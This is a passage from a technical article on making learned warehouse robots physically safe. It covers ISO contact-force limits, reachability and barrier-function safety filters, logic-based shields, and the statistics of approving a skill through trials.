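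One cause is that the estimate of the robot's mass ignores the arm's pose. An outstretched arm and a folded one can feel very different to the person they hit, and Zanella's group notes that the estimate can be too high or too low. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used 0.5 m/s in its tests because the calculated force at that speed exceeds 280 N in some poses but not in others.

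Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from earlier literature. They propose new limits based on tests on 112 people. The doubling for brief contact has better support. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in pinching before it hurts.

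A limit based on pain is cautious if pain begins before injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) assumed this in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, which measured pain from collisions in 90 Korean men. Kirschner and colleagues object that a pain threshold does not indicate how severe an injury would be, which a risk assessment must establish. A pain-based limit may still prevent most injuries, even if it does not help an engineer compare the consequences of exceeding it.

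The 2025 revision settled few of these questions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2:2025 incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066. The separation formula is now in a binding annex and the table of contact limits is in an informative one, but the main text refers to that table and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. Zanella's group confirms that the contact limits did not change, so the values that Behrens and colleagues called preliminary now have the backing of the main standard.

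### Hazards within the limits

The 2025 edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a complete application can be collaborative. The danger from a given force depends partly on the tool the robot is holding. If the warehouse arm presses on a person's hand with 50 N, it is well below the 140 N limit. Spread over a square centimetre, that force produces a pressure of 50 N/cm². If the arm is holding a box cutter with a blade edge 2 cm long and 0.1 mm wide, the same force produces 2,500 N/cm².

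ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, and advises against any contact with sharp objects. But the integrator measures pressure with the tools and objects planned for the job. If the robot later picks up a knife that someone left on a shelf, its speed and force limiters will not detect the hazard.

Other hazards do not depend on the arm's speed or force. An arm can tip a cup of boiling water over someone's hand at 0.1 m/s. It can also stay well within every limit while lifting a 15 kg box by one weak flap, which then tears. If the box falls 1.5 m, it lands at about 5.4 m/s, more than 20 times the 0.25 m/s that ISO 10218 defines as reduced speed. A workspace limit doesn't help either, because it doesn't apply to objects the arm drops.

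Engineers can cover some of these cases with further fixed limits, such as a ban on open containers or a gripper too wide to pick up a knife. These limits restrict which objects the robot handles, but engineers have to anticipate each hazard.

### The cost in working time

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that installers commonly set a constant speed low enough for the possible workplace collision with the strictest limit, which lengthens every work cycle. Suppose the warehouse arm moves a box 1.5 m, with the same acceleration and braking as before. The move takes 2.1 seconds at 1.0 m/s and 7.6 seconds at 0.20 m/s. With two such moves per delivery and 300 deliveries per shift, the lower cap adds about 55 minutes of work per shift.

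Keeping a distance often wastes less time than limiting contact if people only walk past. A worker who passes at 1.6 m/s spends about two seconds within 1.72 m of the arm, so even 300 interruptions would stop it for little more than ten minutes, ignoring the time needed to restart. But if somebody stands at the packing table all day, the arm will hardly ever move. Contact limits make more sense there, and padding can recover some of the speed lost to them. Zanella and colleagues calculate that where pressure sets the limit, doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed.

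Contact limits also take time to re-establish whenever the workplace changes. Kirschner's group needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one contact point and one part of the body. They estimate 5.2 hours for three contact points and two parts of the body, so even a minor change to the installation could stop work for most of a working day.

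## Computing which actions are safe in each state

A fixed limit slows the warehouse robot even in an empty aisle. Software can avoid this by working out which actions are safe in the current state.

### A safe action leaves another safe action

Krasowski and colleagues define the verified safe action set V(s) recursively. An action belongs to V(s) if, for every state s′ that it might lead to,

s′ is safe and V(s′) is not empty.

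This condition keeps the robot safe indefinitely, by induction. If the robot starts in a state with at least one verified safe action and takes such an action, the next state is safe and also has a verified safe action, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument holds whichever action in V(s) the policy picks, so it applies even to a badly trained policy.

Checking only whether the next state is safe gives no such protection. Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s, 0.12 m from a pallet, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The robot would cover 0.11 m and end up 1 cm short of the pallet, so the action passes the check. But the robot would then be moving at 1.2 m/s and would hit the pallet at almost that speed however hard it braked.

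*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) measured how often such short-sighted checks fail. A simulated robot with inertia drove among ten round obstacles while a check looked two steps of 0.01 seconds ahead. The robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its top speed. The check found a permitted command at every step of every trial, so it gave no warning of the collisions.

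### The braking example

Suppose the robot drives straight towards a pallet at 1 m/s, can accelerate or brake by up to 2 m/s², and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. If it chooses a, it covers 0.1 + 0.005a metres during the step and ends at a speed of 1 + 0.1a. Stopping from speed v takes v²/4 metres. The action is safe if the gap left after the step is at least the new braking distance:

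g − 0.1 − 0.005a ≥ (1 + 0.1a)²/4

Here g is the gap before the step. Solving for a gives the safe action set at each gap:

| Gap to the pallet | Safe accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 0.47 m or more | −2 to 2 |
| 0.40 m | −2 to 0.87 |
| 0.30 m | −2 to −0.95 |
| 0.25 m | −2 only |
| Less than 0.25 m | none |

At 0.30 m the robot has to slow down, even though its braking distance is 0.25 m, because it will travel about 10 cm before it can choose another action.

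The rule satisfies the recursive condition. If the gap is at least v²/4 and the robot brakes fully, the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the gap is still large enough at the next step. The states with g ≥ v²/4 therefore form a *control invariant set*, meaning that from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the robot in the set. A robot that starts in this set and follows the rule never reaches the last row of the table, unless a new obstacle enters its path.

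### Planning a way to stop

Because the definition is recursive, the software needs V(s′) to know whether an action is safe, and V(s′) depends on the states after that, and so on. Krasowski's group describes two ways to end the recursion. Engineers can compute a control invariant set in advance, so that the software only has to check that every possible next state lies inside it. Or the software can plan ahead from the current state until the robot reaches a *safe terminal set*, such as standing still in a place where it may stay.

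The second approach is a form of predictive control. Suppose the gap is 0.40 m and the policy proposes an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². The software plans one step at that acceleration followed by full braking, finds that the robot would stop about 2 cm short of the pallet, and accepts the action. At the next step it tries to make a new plan. If it fails, the robot carries out the rest of the old plan, which the software has already checked.

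This method examines only the paths the robot could take from its current state, which makes it practical for more complicated robots. But the plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. If it covers only four steps, one for the proposed action and three for braking, the robot can never cruise faster than 0.6 m/s, even in an empty aisle. The terminal set also has to be safe for as long as the robot may stay there, so it can't include standing still in front of a fire exit.

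### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the largest control invariant set by treating safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the robot safe, and an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within stated bounds, such as the most slippery floor. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states, for example the gap to the pallet. The worst margin that the robot can guarantee from step k until a final step K is

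m(s, k) = min( ℓ(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of m(s′, k+1) ).

The calculation starts at the final step, K, where m(s, K) = ℓ(s), and works backwards. Any state with a positive result is safe until step K. If the results stop changing as the software adds more steps, they hold indefinitely. In the braking example, a robot moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 0.40 m has a margin of 0.15 m, the gap that remains after full braking.

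The standard method stores m for every point on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, meaning the quantities that describe the robot. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 81 points per dimension for a two-aircraft problem with three dimensions, or about 530,000 points. The same spacing takes 43 million points in four dimensions and 282 billion in six, so the exact method is practical up to about four dimensions. The warehouse robot has about 16: position, heading and speed for the base, and an angle and a speed for each of six joints. Engineers could compute an exact set for the base alone and treat the arm as a fixed shape, or split the problem if the equations separate into independent parts.

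Recent work replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) solved test problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a safety filter that took more than 16,000 sensor values as input, ran in real time and kept a physical model car from colliding.

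A network satisfies the equation only approximately, and where its margin is too high it can label an unsafe state as safe. In a six-dimensional aircraft problem, Givens's group found that a standard network, DeepReach, mislabelled 1.2% of unsafe states in this way. Their own training method, which penalises margins that are too high more heavily, reduced the figure to 0.06%. But when a second aircraft pursued the first as aggressively as it could, collisions still occurred with their method in 7.8% of trials that began in safe states, compared with 9.8% with DeepReach and 16% without any filter.

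A learned safe set with fewer errors can also leave out more safe states. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested a learned safe set for a ten-dimensional quadrotor, for which no exact solution was available. The quadrotor collided in at most 0.16% of simulated flights, but among dense obstacles the learned set included only 79% of the states in a reference safe set.

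Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 random states to derive a bound on the remaining error that holds, with 99.9% confidence, for 99% of states. The other 1% might include the narrow gaps where a warehouse robot often operates. Learned reachability therefore gives probabilistic assurance at best, while the exact method guarantees safety within its model.

### Enclosing every possible next state

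*Set-based reachability* accounts for uncertainty by calculating with sets of states instead of single states. The software computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in after an action, and approves the action only if that whole set lies inside a control invariant set.

Walter and colleagues use *zonotopes*, which are symmetric shapes such as boxes and hexagons. A zonotope has a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are directions, and contains every point c + Gβ where each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. Software can shift, stretch and add zonotopes quickly, even in many dimensions. Deciding exactly whether one zonotope fits inside another can take an extremely long time, so Walter's group uses a faster test that sometimes rejects a zonotope that fits but never accepts one that doesn't.

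Uncertainty can greatly shrink the set of actions verified as safe. Suppose the robot's sensors measure a gap of 0.40 m and a speed of 1 m/s, but may be wrong by up to 2 cm and 0.05 m/s. In the worst case, the gap is 0.38 m and the speed is 1.05 m/s. The highest acceleration that the software can verify as safe falls from 0.87 m/s² to just below zero, so the robot is not allowed to speed up.

### Barrier functions

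A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside the set where the robot must stay. The software permits a command only if

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant called the gain. The robot may approach the edge of the set, but more and more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall any further. Some designs replace γh with another increasing function of h. For many robots, a standard solver can find the permitted command closest to the proposed one within a control step, which explains much of the method's popularity.

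For the braking robot, a suitable function is h = g − v²/4, the gap minus the braking distance. Its rate of change is −v − va/2. Full braking makes this rate zero, so the robot always has a permitted command inside the set. At 1 m/s and a gap of 0.40 m, h is 0.15 and the condition becomes a ≤ 0.3γ − 2. The highest permitted acceleration is then −0.5 m/s² with a gain of 5 and 1 m/s² with a gain of 10.

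The higher figure exceeds the true limit of 0.87 m/s² because the barrier condition applies at each instant, while the robot holds its acceleration for a tenth of a second. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for that long, it has 0.295 m left but needs 0.3025 m to stop. The engineers would have to lower the gain, shorten the control step or use a condition that accounts for the step length.

### Barrier functions assumed to be valid

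Kim argues that many claims of safety based on barrier functions are empty because nobody has checked that the function is valid. A *candidate* is easy to find, since any smooth function that is negative wherever the robot would be in collision will do. A *valid* barrier function must also leave at least one permitted command that the motors can execute in every state of the safe set. The usual safety theorem applies only to valid functions. Engineers who assume validity are in effect assuming that a safe controller exists, so their conclusion that the robot is safe is circular.

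The gap g by itself is a poor candidate for the warehouse robot because the set it describes includes a robot 0.1 m from the pallet and moving toward it at 1 m/s, which no permitted braking can stop in time. Kim gives the extreme example of a robot that touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light. On the empty assumption, this robot counts as safe because its position is not yet in violation.

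According to Kim, some experiments hide the problem by using robots that can stop instantly. In simulations of a point that moved at whatever velocity it was given, and of an arm controlled through its joint velocities, there were no collisions whichever barrier function was used. There were none even with the short-sighted check that failed badly on the robot with inertia. When the robot with inertia used a barrier function, the results depended on the gain. With gains of 1 and 2, it never collided in 100 trials at any of five top speeds. With a gain of 5, it collided in 50% to 82% of trials. Kim adds that the collision-free runs do not prove the lower gains valid.

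Moving obstacles are harder still. In another of Kim's simulations, a robot crossed a space with 20 of them and collided in 19.4% of runs. Adding a reward for respecting the barrier condition during training lowered this to 15.6%. A run-time filter without that reward lowered it to 10.8%, and using both lowered it to 9.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions partly to conflicts between constraints, since dodging one obstacle may mean moving towards another.

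Later work mostly supports the criticism. In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) agree that unverified barrier functions lead to unjustified claims, but add that a condition may be impossible to satisfy for two reasons. If the robot cannot be kept inside the set, no barrier function will help, and engineers must shrink the set or improve the motors. Otherwise, they may only need a different function or gain.

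This distinction matters when repairing the condition. Kim describes the condition as easier to satisfy with a lower gain, because the robot starts slowing down earlier. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which the system drifts to the edge of its safe set and stops there, but its motors are too weak to stop it sooner. Halving the gain makes the condition impossible to satisfy in part of the set, because it requires a slower approach than the motors can manage, even though the system could always have stayed inside.

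They also prove that a valid barrier function h stays valid if its values at any finite number of points inside the set are changed to any positive numbers. A higher h therefore does not mean that the robot is safer, and a training reward based on h may favour states closer to the edge of the set.

For some systems, it is possible to prove that a candidate function is valid. Engineers often use sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation method, but Panja and Platzer (2026) warn in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* that rounding errors in the solvers can undermine its results. The paper gives logical rules for proving that a candidate is valid. These rules meet Kim's requirement for verification, but somebody still has to find a suitable function, which Walter's group considers difficult for complex robots.

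### Shields made from rules about order

Some safety rules concern the order of events rather than a distance or a speed, such as "after a person enters the aisle, the arm stays folded until the person leaves". Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Alshiekh and colleagues use these rules and a simplified model of the surroundings, with finitely many states, to build a game in which the environment and the robot take turns. The robot wins if it never breaks a rule.

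A simple version of the braking problem shows how software solves the game. Suppose the robot is d empty floor cells from a pallet and moves k cells per step. At each step it can change k by at most one and then moves, and it crashes if it moves more than d cells. The software first removes the states in which every choice causes a crash, such as k = 3 with one empty cell. It then removes the states in which every choice leads to a crash or to a removed state. With k = 3 and two empty cells, for example, the robot can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to 2, which leaves it next to the pallet at a speed of 2, a state already removed. The software repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The robot can always win from the remaining states, and the shield permits every action that keeps it among them.

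The result is exact for the finite model, and the shield can ignore details that do not affect the rules. But the model must include everything that might happen in the real environment, and it grows quickly as it combines more objects, people and rules. If the model allows a person to appear in any cell at any time, the robot may have no move that guarantees safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead lets the robot take small risks. In a case study of service robots in a warehouse, learning with this shield led to fewer safety violations and better performance than learning without one, but the shield did not rule violations out.

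### Theorem proving with a check on the model

A theorem prover can establish a rule for all speeds and gaps at once, without a grid. Engineers describe the robot as a program that alternates between a control decision and a period of motion, and then prove a statement of the form

starting conditions → [(control; motion)*] no collision.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that the result holds however they turn out. To prove it, the engineers choose a condition, here g ≥ v²/2B, where B is the strongest braking available. They prove that the condition is true at the start, that each round of control and motion preserves it, and that it rules out a collision. This is the earlier induction with symbols instead of numbers. The proof then covers a rule such as "accelerate at A for up to T seconds only if

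g ≥ v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)".

With A and B both 2 m/s², T = 0.1 seconds and v = 1 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.47 m, which matches the table above. If the engineers fit different brakes, they can change B without a new proof.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, apply such proofs to a learning robot through two run-time checks, which software derives from the proof. A *controller monitor* tests whether the proved program could have chosen the proposed action. A *model monitor* tests whether what happened next fits the model's equations. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, the theorem prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, so the run-time check needs only arithmetic.

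A model monitor can detect a wet floor, but perhaps too late. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and starts to brake 0.25 m from a pallet. After a tenth of a second its speed is 0.9 m/s instead of the expected 0.8, and the monitor reports that the model is wrong. By then the robot is 0.155 m from the pallet and, at this rate of braking, needs another 0.405 m to stop.

Fulton and Platzer therefore let the robot start with several candidate models. The robot may take only actions that are safe under all of them, and it discards any model that observations contradict. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that might brake at either 1 or 2 m/s² would at first keep 0.5 m from obstacles. If a test stop ruled out the weaker braking, it could reduce this distance to 0.25 m. The proof holds only if one of the candidate models is correct and stays correct. The second condition would fail if the robot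 ruled out a wet floor in one aisle and then met one in the next.

### Redefining the action space

The methods described so far let the policy propose an unsafe action and then block or change it. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", instead gives the policy a new set of actions, all of which satisfy the constraints. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the method's developers, compares this with moving on a sphere, where a point whose velocity is always tangent to the surface never leaves it.

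Safety limits are usually inequalities, k(s) ≤ 0, which describe a region and not a surface. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, add a *slack variable* μ ≥ 0 that measures the remaining room, so that the limit becomes the equation k(s) + μ = 0. The states and slack values that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The software converts the policy's output u into a command with three parts:

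command = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu

The first part cancels the drift ψ, which is how the constraint would change if the robot did nothing. The second corrects any accumulated error c = k(s) + μ with strength λ. The third moves the robot along the columns of B, which are tangent to the surface. The matrix J⁺ converts a desired change in the constraint into commands.

Suppose the warehouse robot could change speed instantly and the slack is its gap to a pallet. With typical settings, if the policy commands 1 m/s towards the pallet, the robot moves at 0.99 m/s when the gap is 40 cm, at 0.27 m/s when it is 5 cm, and not at all when it is zero. These figures assume unit-length tangent directions and a slack that changes in proportion to e^(5μ) − 1. The policy can output any number, and the software doesn't need a solver or a separate fallback action.

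The original method also slows the robot when it moves away from a limit. At a gap of 5 cm, a request to back away at 1 m/s would produce only 0.27 m/s. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by scaling down only the actions that move towards a limit, and the simulated robots learned significantly faster.

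Liu's group used ATACOM to keep training a real robot arm while it played air hockey, a fast game with frequent contact. But engineers must supply the constraints that the method enforces. For a base with inertia, they would need to constrain the gap minus the braking distance, as with a barrier function, rather than the gap alone. The robot must also have enough independent controls for the limits that are active at the same time. A base that can only drive and turn might not satisfy three limits at once in a crowded corner.

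The developers acknowledge two more weaknesses. Because the controller works in discrete steps, it causes small violations, which a faster controller can reduce but not eliminate. The method also does not plan ahead for things the robot cannot control. AIhub's article gives the example of prey that dodges each predator at every step until a group of them surrounds it.

### When the robot does not match the model

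The main objection to all these methods is that their proofs depend on a model of the robot. Engineers can reduce the risk of a mismatch by *conformance testing*, in which they record how the real robot moves and enlarge the disturbances in the model until its predicted sets contain every measurement. If the weakest of several hundred test stops reached 2.1 m/s², a model with braking of at least 2 m/s² conforms to the data. But the tests don't show how the robot will brake in conditions that nobody tried, such as spilled oil or worn tyres.

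A safety margin can cover errors up to a known size. Givens's group trained networks with different margins, then made the pursuing aircraft faster and the other one slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed roughly level until the mismatch reached the size of the margin, and then rose. But larger margins also reduced the overlap between the learned and exact unsafe sets, roughly in proportion to the margin. Liu and colleagues prove a weaker property for ATACOM, that bounded disturbances lead to bounded violations, which may not be zero.

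People's movements are hard to bound. Kim notes that a moving obstacle acts like a drift the robot cannot control, so a proof must assume a maximum speed for the obstacle, just as the protective distance does. If people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, the gap needed by a robot moving at 1 m/s grows from 0.25 m to 1.05 m.

For some events no useful bound exists. A worker may step out from behind a shelf 0.1 m in front of the robot, or a pallet may fall from above. If the engineers include such events in the model, the robot must crawl past every shelf or may have no safe actions. If the engineers leave them out, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply when such an event happens. A fixed speed cap still helps in that case, because a robot that hits someone at 1 m/s has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 m/s.

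These methods suit driving and braking much better than handling objects. The equations for a wheeled base are short, and engineers can measure most of their constants in a day. Engineers have no equally reliable equations for how a half-full sack will deform in a gripper.

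## Testing a learned skill before approving it

Engineers who have no equations for a half-full sack can still have the robot pick up sacks and count how often it fails. These counts support a precise claim only if the engineers decide beforehand what to count and how many trials to run. A *competence test* is a planned series of trials that checks, at a stated confidence level, whether a skill's failure rate is no higher than a stated limit under stated operating conditions.

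### Planning the test

The test plan first defines the skill and its operating conditions. For the warehouse robot, the skill could be "pick up a box from a shelf", and the conditions could be closed cartons of up to 15 kg, shelves up to 1.6 m high, normal lighting and a stationary base. The trials have to use a random sample of the boxes and shelves the robot will encounter at work, because testers who choose the boxes themselves may favour easy ones without noticing.

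Testers also need a clear definition of failure. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table. Two considered this a failure and one a success. The paper recommends that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and somebody else score the trials, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to spot.

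Automatic scoring needs checking too. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of a benchmark's 200 simulated scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

The definition of success should cover harm done during the task as well as the final result. Kress-Gazit's group compared several policies for a two-armed robot that flipped and served pancakes. One policy succeeded in 11 of 17 trials but collided with something in two of them. Another succeeded in only 4 of 23 but never collided.

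More harmful failures call for lower limits. If the warehouse robot leaves a box on the shelf, somebody only has to fetch it, so the engineers might tolerate this in 5% of attempts, or 15 times in a shift of 300 deliveries. They might accept a dropped box in 0.1% of attempts, or about once in three shifts. The limit for hitting a person would be far lower.

Finally, the engineers decide how many trials to run and how many failures to accept. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) explain the statistics for policies trained on human demonstrations in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, and advise documenting the plan before the first trial.

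### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the skill fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The engineers choose a small number δ, the highest chance they will accept of approving a skill that is worse than the limit. A failure-free run then rules out every p for which (1 − p)^N is less than δ. Solving for p gives

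p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N), with confidence 1 − δ.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is roughly 3/N. The number of trials needed grows in proportion as the limit gets stricter:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 95% | about 3 million |

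The confidence level describes the test, not the probability that this particular robot is good enough. For example, a skill that fails 6% of the time has a 2.6% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe an automated test station that ran about 850 trials of a drawer task per day. At that pace, 3,000 trials take four days and 3 million take almost ten years. Engineers can therefore test directly whether a robot drops boxes 0.1% of the time, but not whether it has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody.

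Each failure during testing raises the number of trials required. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good skills. A skill that fails only 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing the 59-trial test. If the engineers plan 93 trials and allow at most one failure, passing still rules out failure rates above 5% with 95% confidence, and the same skill's chance of passing rises to 76%.

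### How little small tests show

Most published tests are much smaller than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that reported experiments on real robots, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among papers that gave the number of trials for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. A robot that succeeds in all ten trials could still have a failure rate of almost 26%, at 95% confidence.

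Doubling the number of trials helps only somewhat. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the usual two-sided 95% interval for the success rate starts at 83.2%. The one-sided upper bound on the failure rate, from the formula above, is 13.9%, and it falls to 5.8% after 50 successes in 50 trials. The uncertainty is larger for intermediate success rates. *RoboLab* (2026) puts it at about 30 percentage points either way for ten trials near 50% success, and recommends at least 100 trials per task.

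Vincent's group tested a policy on a real robot arm that poured ice from a red cup, and it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials (76%). From this result, they could conclude only that the true success rate is at least 64%, with 95% confidence. The policy therefore passes if the owner requires a 60% success rate but not if the owner requires 70%, even though the observed rate is higher than both.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, using a test that detects the difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A developer who tries two versions of a picking skill 20 times each will often choose the worse one.

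### Stopping early

Testers are tempted to stop as soon as the results look good, or to continue when they look bad. Doing either invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, which assumes that the results did not affect the number of trials.

A skill that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-trial test. Suppose that after one failure the testers extend the test to 93 trials and allow one failure, and after a second failure they extend it to 124 trials and allow two. Each test is valid at 95% confidence if the testers plan it in advance, but using all three in succession gives the skill a 9.3% chance of approval. If the testers could keep extending the test forever, the skill would be certain to pass eventually.

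A *sequential test* lets testers check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. In one version, they keep a score that measures how much better a 1% failure rate explains the results than a 5% rate does. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The testers approve the skill if the score reaches 20. A skill that fails at least 5% of the time has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching that score, however often they check.

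This flexibility lets testers give up on a bad skill early or continue with a promising one, but it requires some extra trials. A skill with no failures needs 73 trials instead of 59, and a skill with one failure needs 113 instead of 93. Abuelsamen and Vincent's group point out that testers need a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all valid together, when they report the result.

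Sequential tests also help developers compare policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a method that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough or it reaches a preset maximum number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, which give credit for partial progress and can reduce the number of trials further. Abuelsamen cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores but only 18 with graded scores. But a graded score does not bound the rate of dropped boxes, so an approver still has to count them.

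### Counting unsafe successes as failures

CORE-RL, a framework by GS and colleagues, is for buyers who can run a supplier's policy but not inspect it. It counts a trial as a failure if the policy's total safety cost exceeds a set limit or if the policy doesn't achieve its task, so a policy can't pass by staying safe and doing nothing.

The researchers trained 12 policies, using four training methods on each of three simulated robots, and ran each policy 10,000 times. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, and only two did. One policy for a four-legged robot failed at its task in 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

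A policy for a car-like robot was a closer case. Its bounds were 2.0% for task failures and 3.4% for safety violations, so it would have passed either test alone. But at least one of the two occurred in 4.6% of runs, which gave a bound of 5.1%, so the policy failed the combined test.

The result depended on a correction for multiple tests. The researchers tested each policy in nine settings, including some with noise in its sensors and motors, and wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds were correct together. They therefore used about 98.9% confidence for each bound. At 90% confidence for each, the car's bound would have been about 4.9%. If the warehouse engineers tested picking in nine settings by the same rule, they would need 88 failure-free trials in each setting instead of 45.

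One of the two successful policies, for a simple wheeled robot, failed in 2.9% of runs without noise. Adding motor noise hardly changed the failure rate, but adding a small amount of sensor noise raised it to 39%. An approval based only on the noise-free runs would therefore be a poor guide to how the robot would perform in a warehouse where dust could interfere with its sensors.

The bound depends on the safety budget as much as on the statistics. A run counted as safe if its total cost was at most 100, although training had aimed for an average of 25. When the researchers lowered the budget to 25, the wheeled robot's average bound under small adversarial disturbances rose from 3.3% to 47.5%. They have not yet tested the framework on a real system.

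### Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Random trials spend much of their time on easy cases. In *ROBOGATE*, Azuki Kim (2026) instead looks for the boundary between conditions where a skill works and those where it fails. Kim tested simulated arms that picked up and placed objects under the control of a hand-written program.

For the main arm, the simulations varied eight conditions, including the object's weight, size and friction. The first stage had 20,000 runs, half on the main arm and half on a second arm with a suction gripper, spread evenly over the possible conditions. The second stage added 10,000 runs on the main arm, in the ranges where it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. The extra runs improved predictions only modestly. Given one random success and one random failure, a risk model using all the main arm's data ranked the failure as riskier 78% of the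 time, compared with 75% for a model using only its first-stage data.

The search produced a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m), for an object of m kilograms.

The result is 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 0.62. The paper also recommends using the arm only where friction exceeds 0.49, but that is another 50% point and so a poor limit for approval. The search is better suited to finding conditions to exclude, and engineers still need to randomly test the remaining ones.

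For approval, RoboGate has five thresholds, and a policy must meet all of them:

- It grasps the object successfully in at least 92% of trials.
- It takes at most 1.1 times as long as the baseline program.
- It never collides with anything.
- It drops the object in at most 3% of trials.
- It misses the object at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline.

Azuki Kim tested a hand-written program and seven vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions, in 68 simulated scenarios. The program succeeded in every scenario, and none of the VLAs succeeded in any. One VLA, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on a standard benchmark in another simulator.

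This result is strong evidence that a benchmark score does not carry over to a new setting, but weaker evidence about the simulators themselves, because the objects, scenes and camera positions also differed. The hand-written program's perfect score also calls for caution, because such a program succeeded in only 33% of the runs covering the full range of conditions on the same type of arm.

### Does "zero collisions" justify approval?

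RoboGate's collision threshold does not specify a number of trials. If the 68 scenarios were a random sample of the robot's work, a run without collisions would show only that the collision rate is below 4.3%, at 95% confidence. That could still mean up to 13 collisions in a shift of 300 deliveries. A policy that collides in 1% of deliveries would pass about half the time.

The scenarios consist of 20 ordinary cases, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial cases and 23 with randomised conditions. This mixture is good for finding faults, but because it is not a random sample, the results do not give a collision rate for a particular warehouse.

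A policy can also avoid collisions only because it fails at its task. The version of GR00T that scored 97.65% elsewhere had no collisions in the 68 scenarios because it missed the object every time. RoboGate rejected it on the other thresholds. A developer who improved its grasping would still need to test for collisions again, since the arm would then be moving objects among obstacles.

A count of collision-free deliveries can support a limited approval. If a warehouse robot moves slowly enough that contact is harmless, a few thousand deliveries without a collision may be enough. If a collision could seriously injure somebody, the engineers also need speed limits, calculated safe sets, or a proof about the policy's network.

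### When the trials do not represent the job

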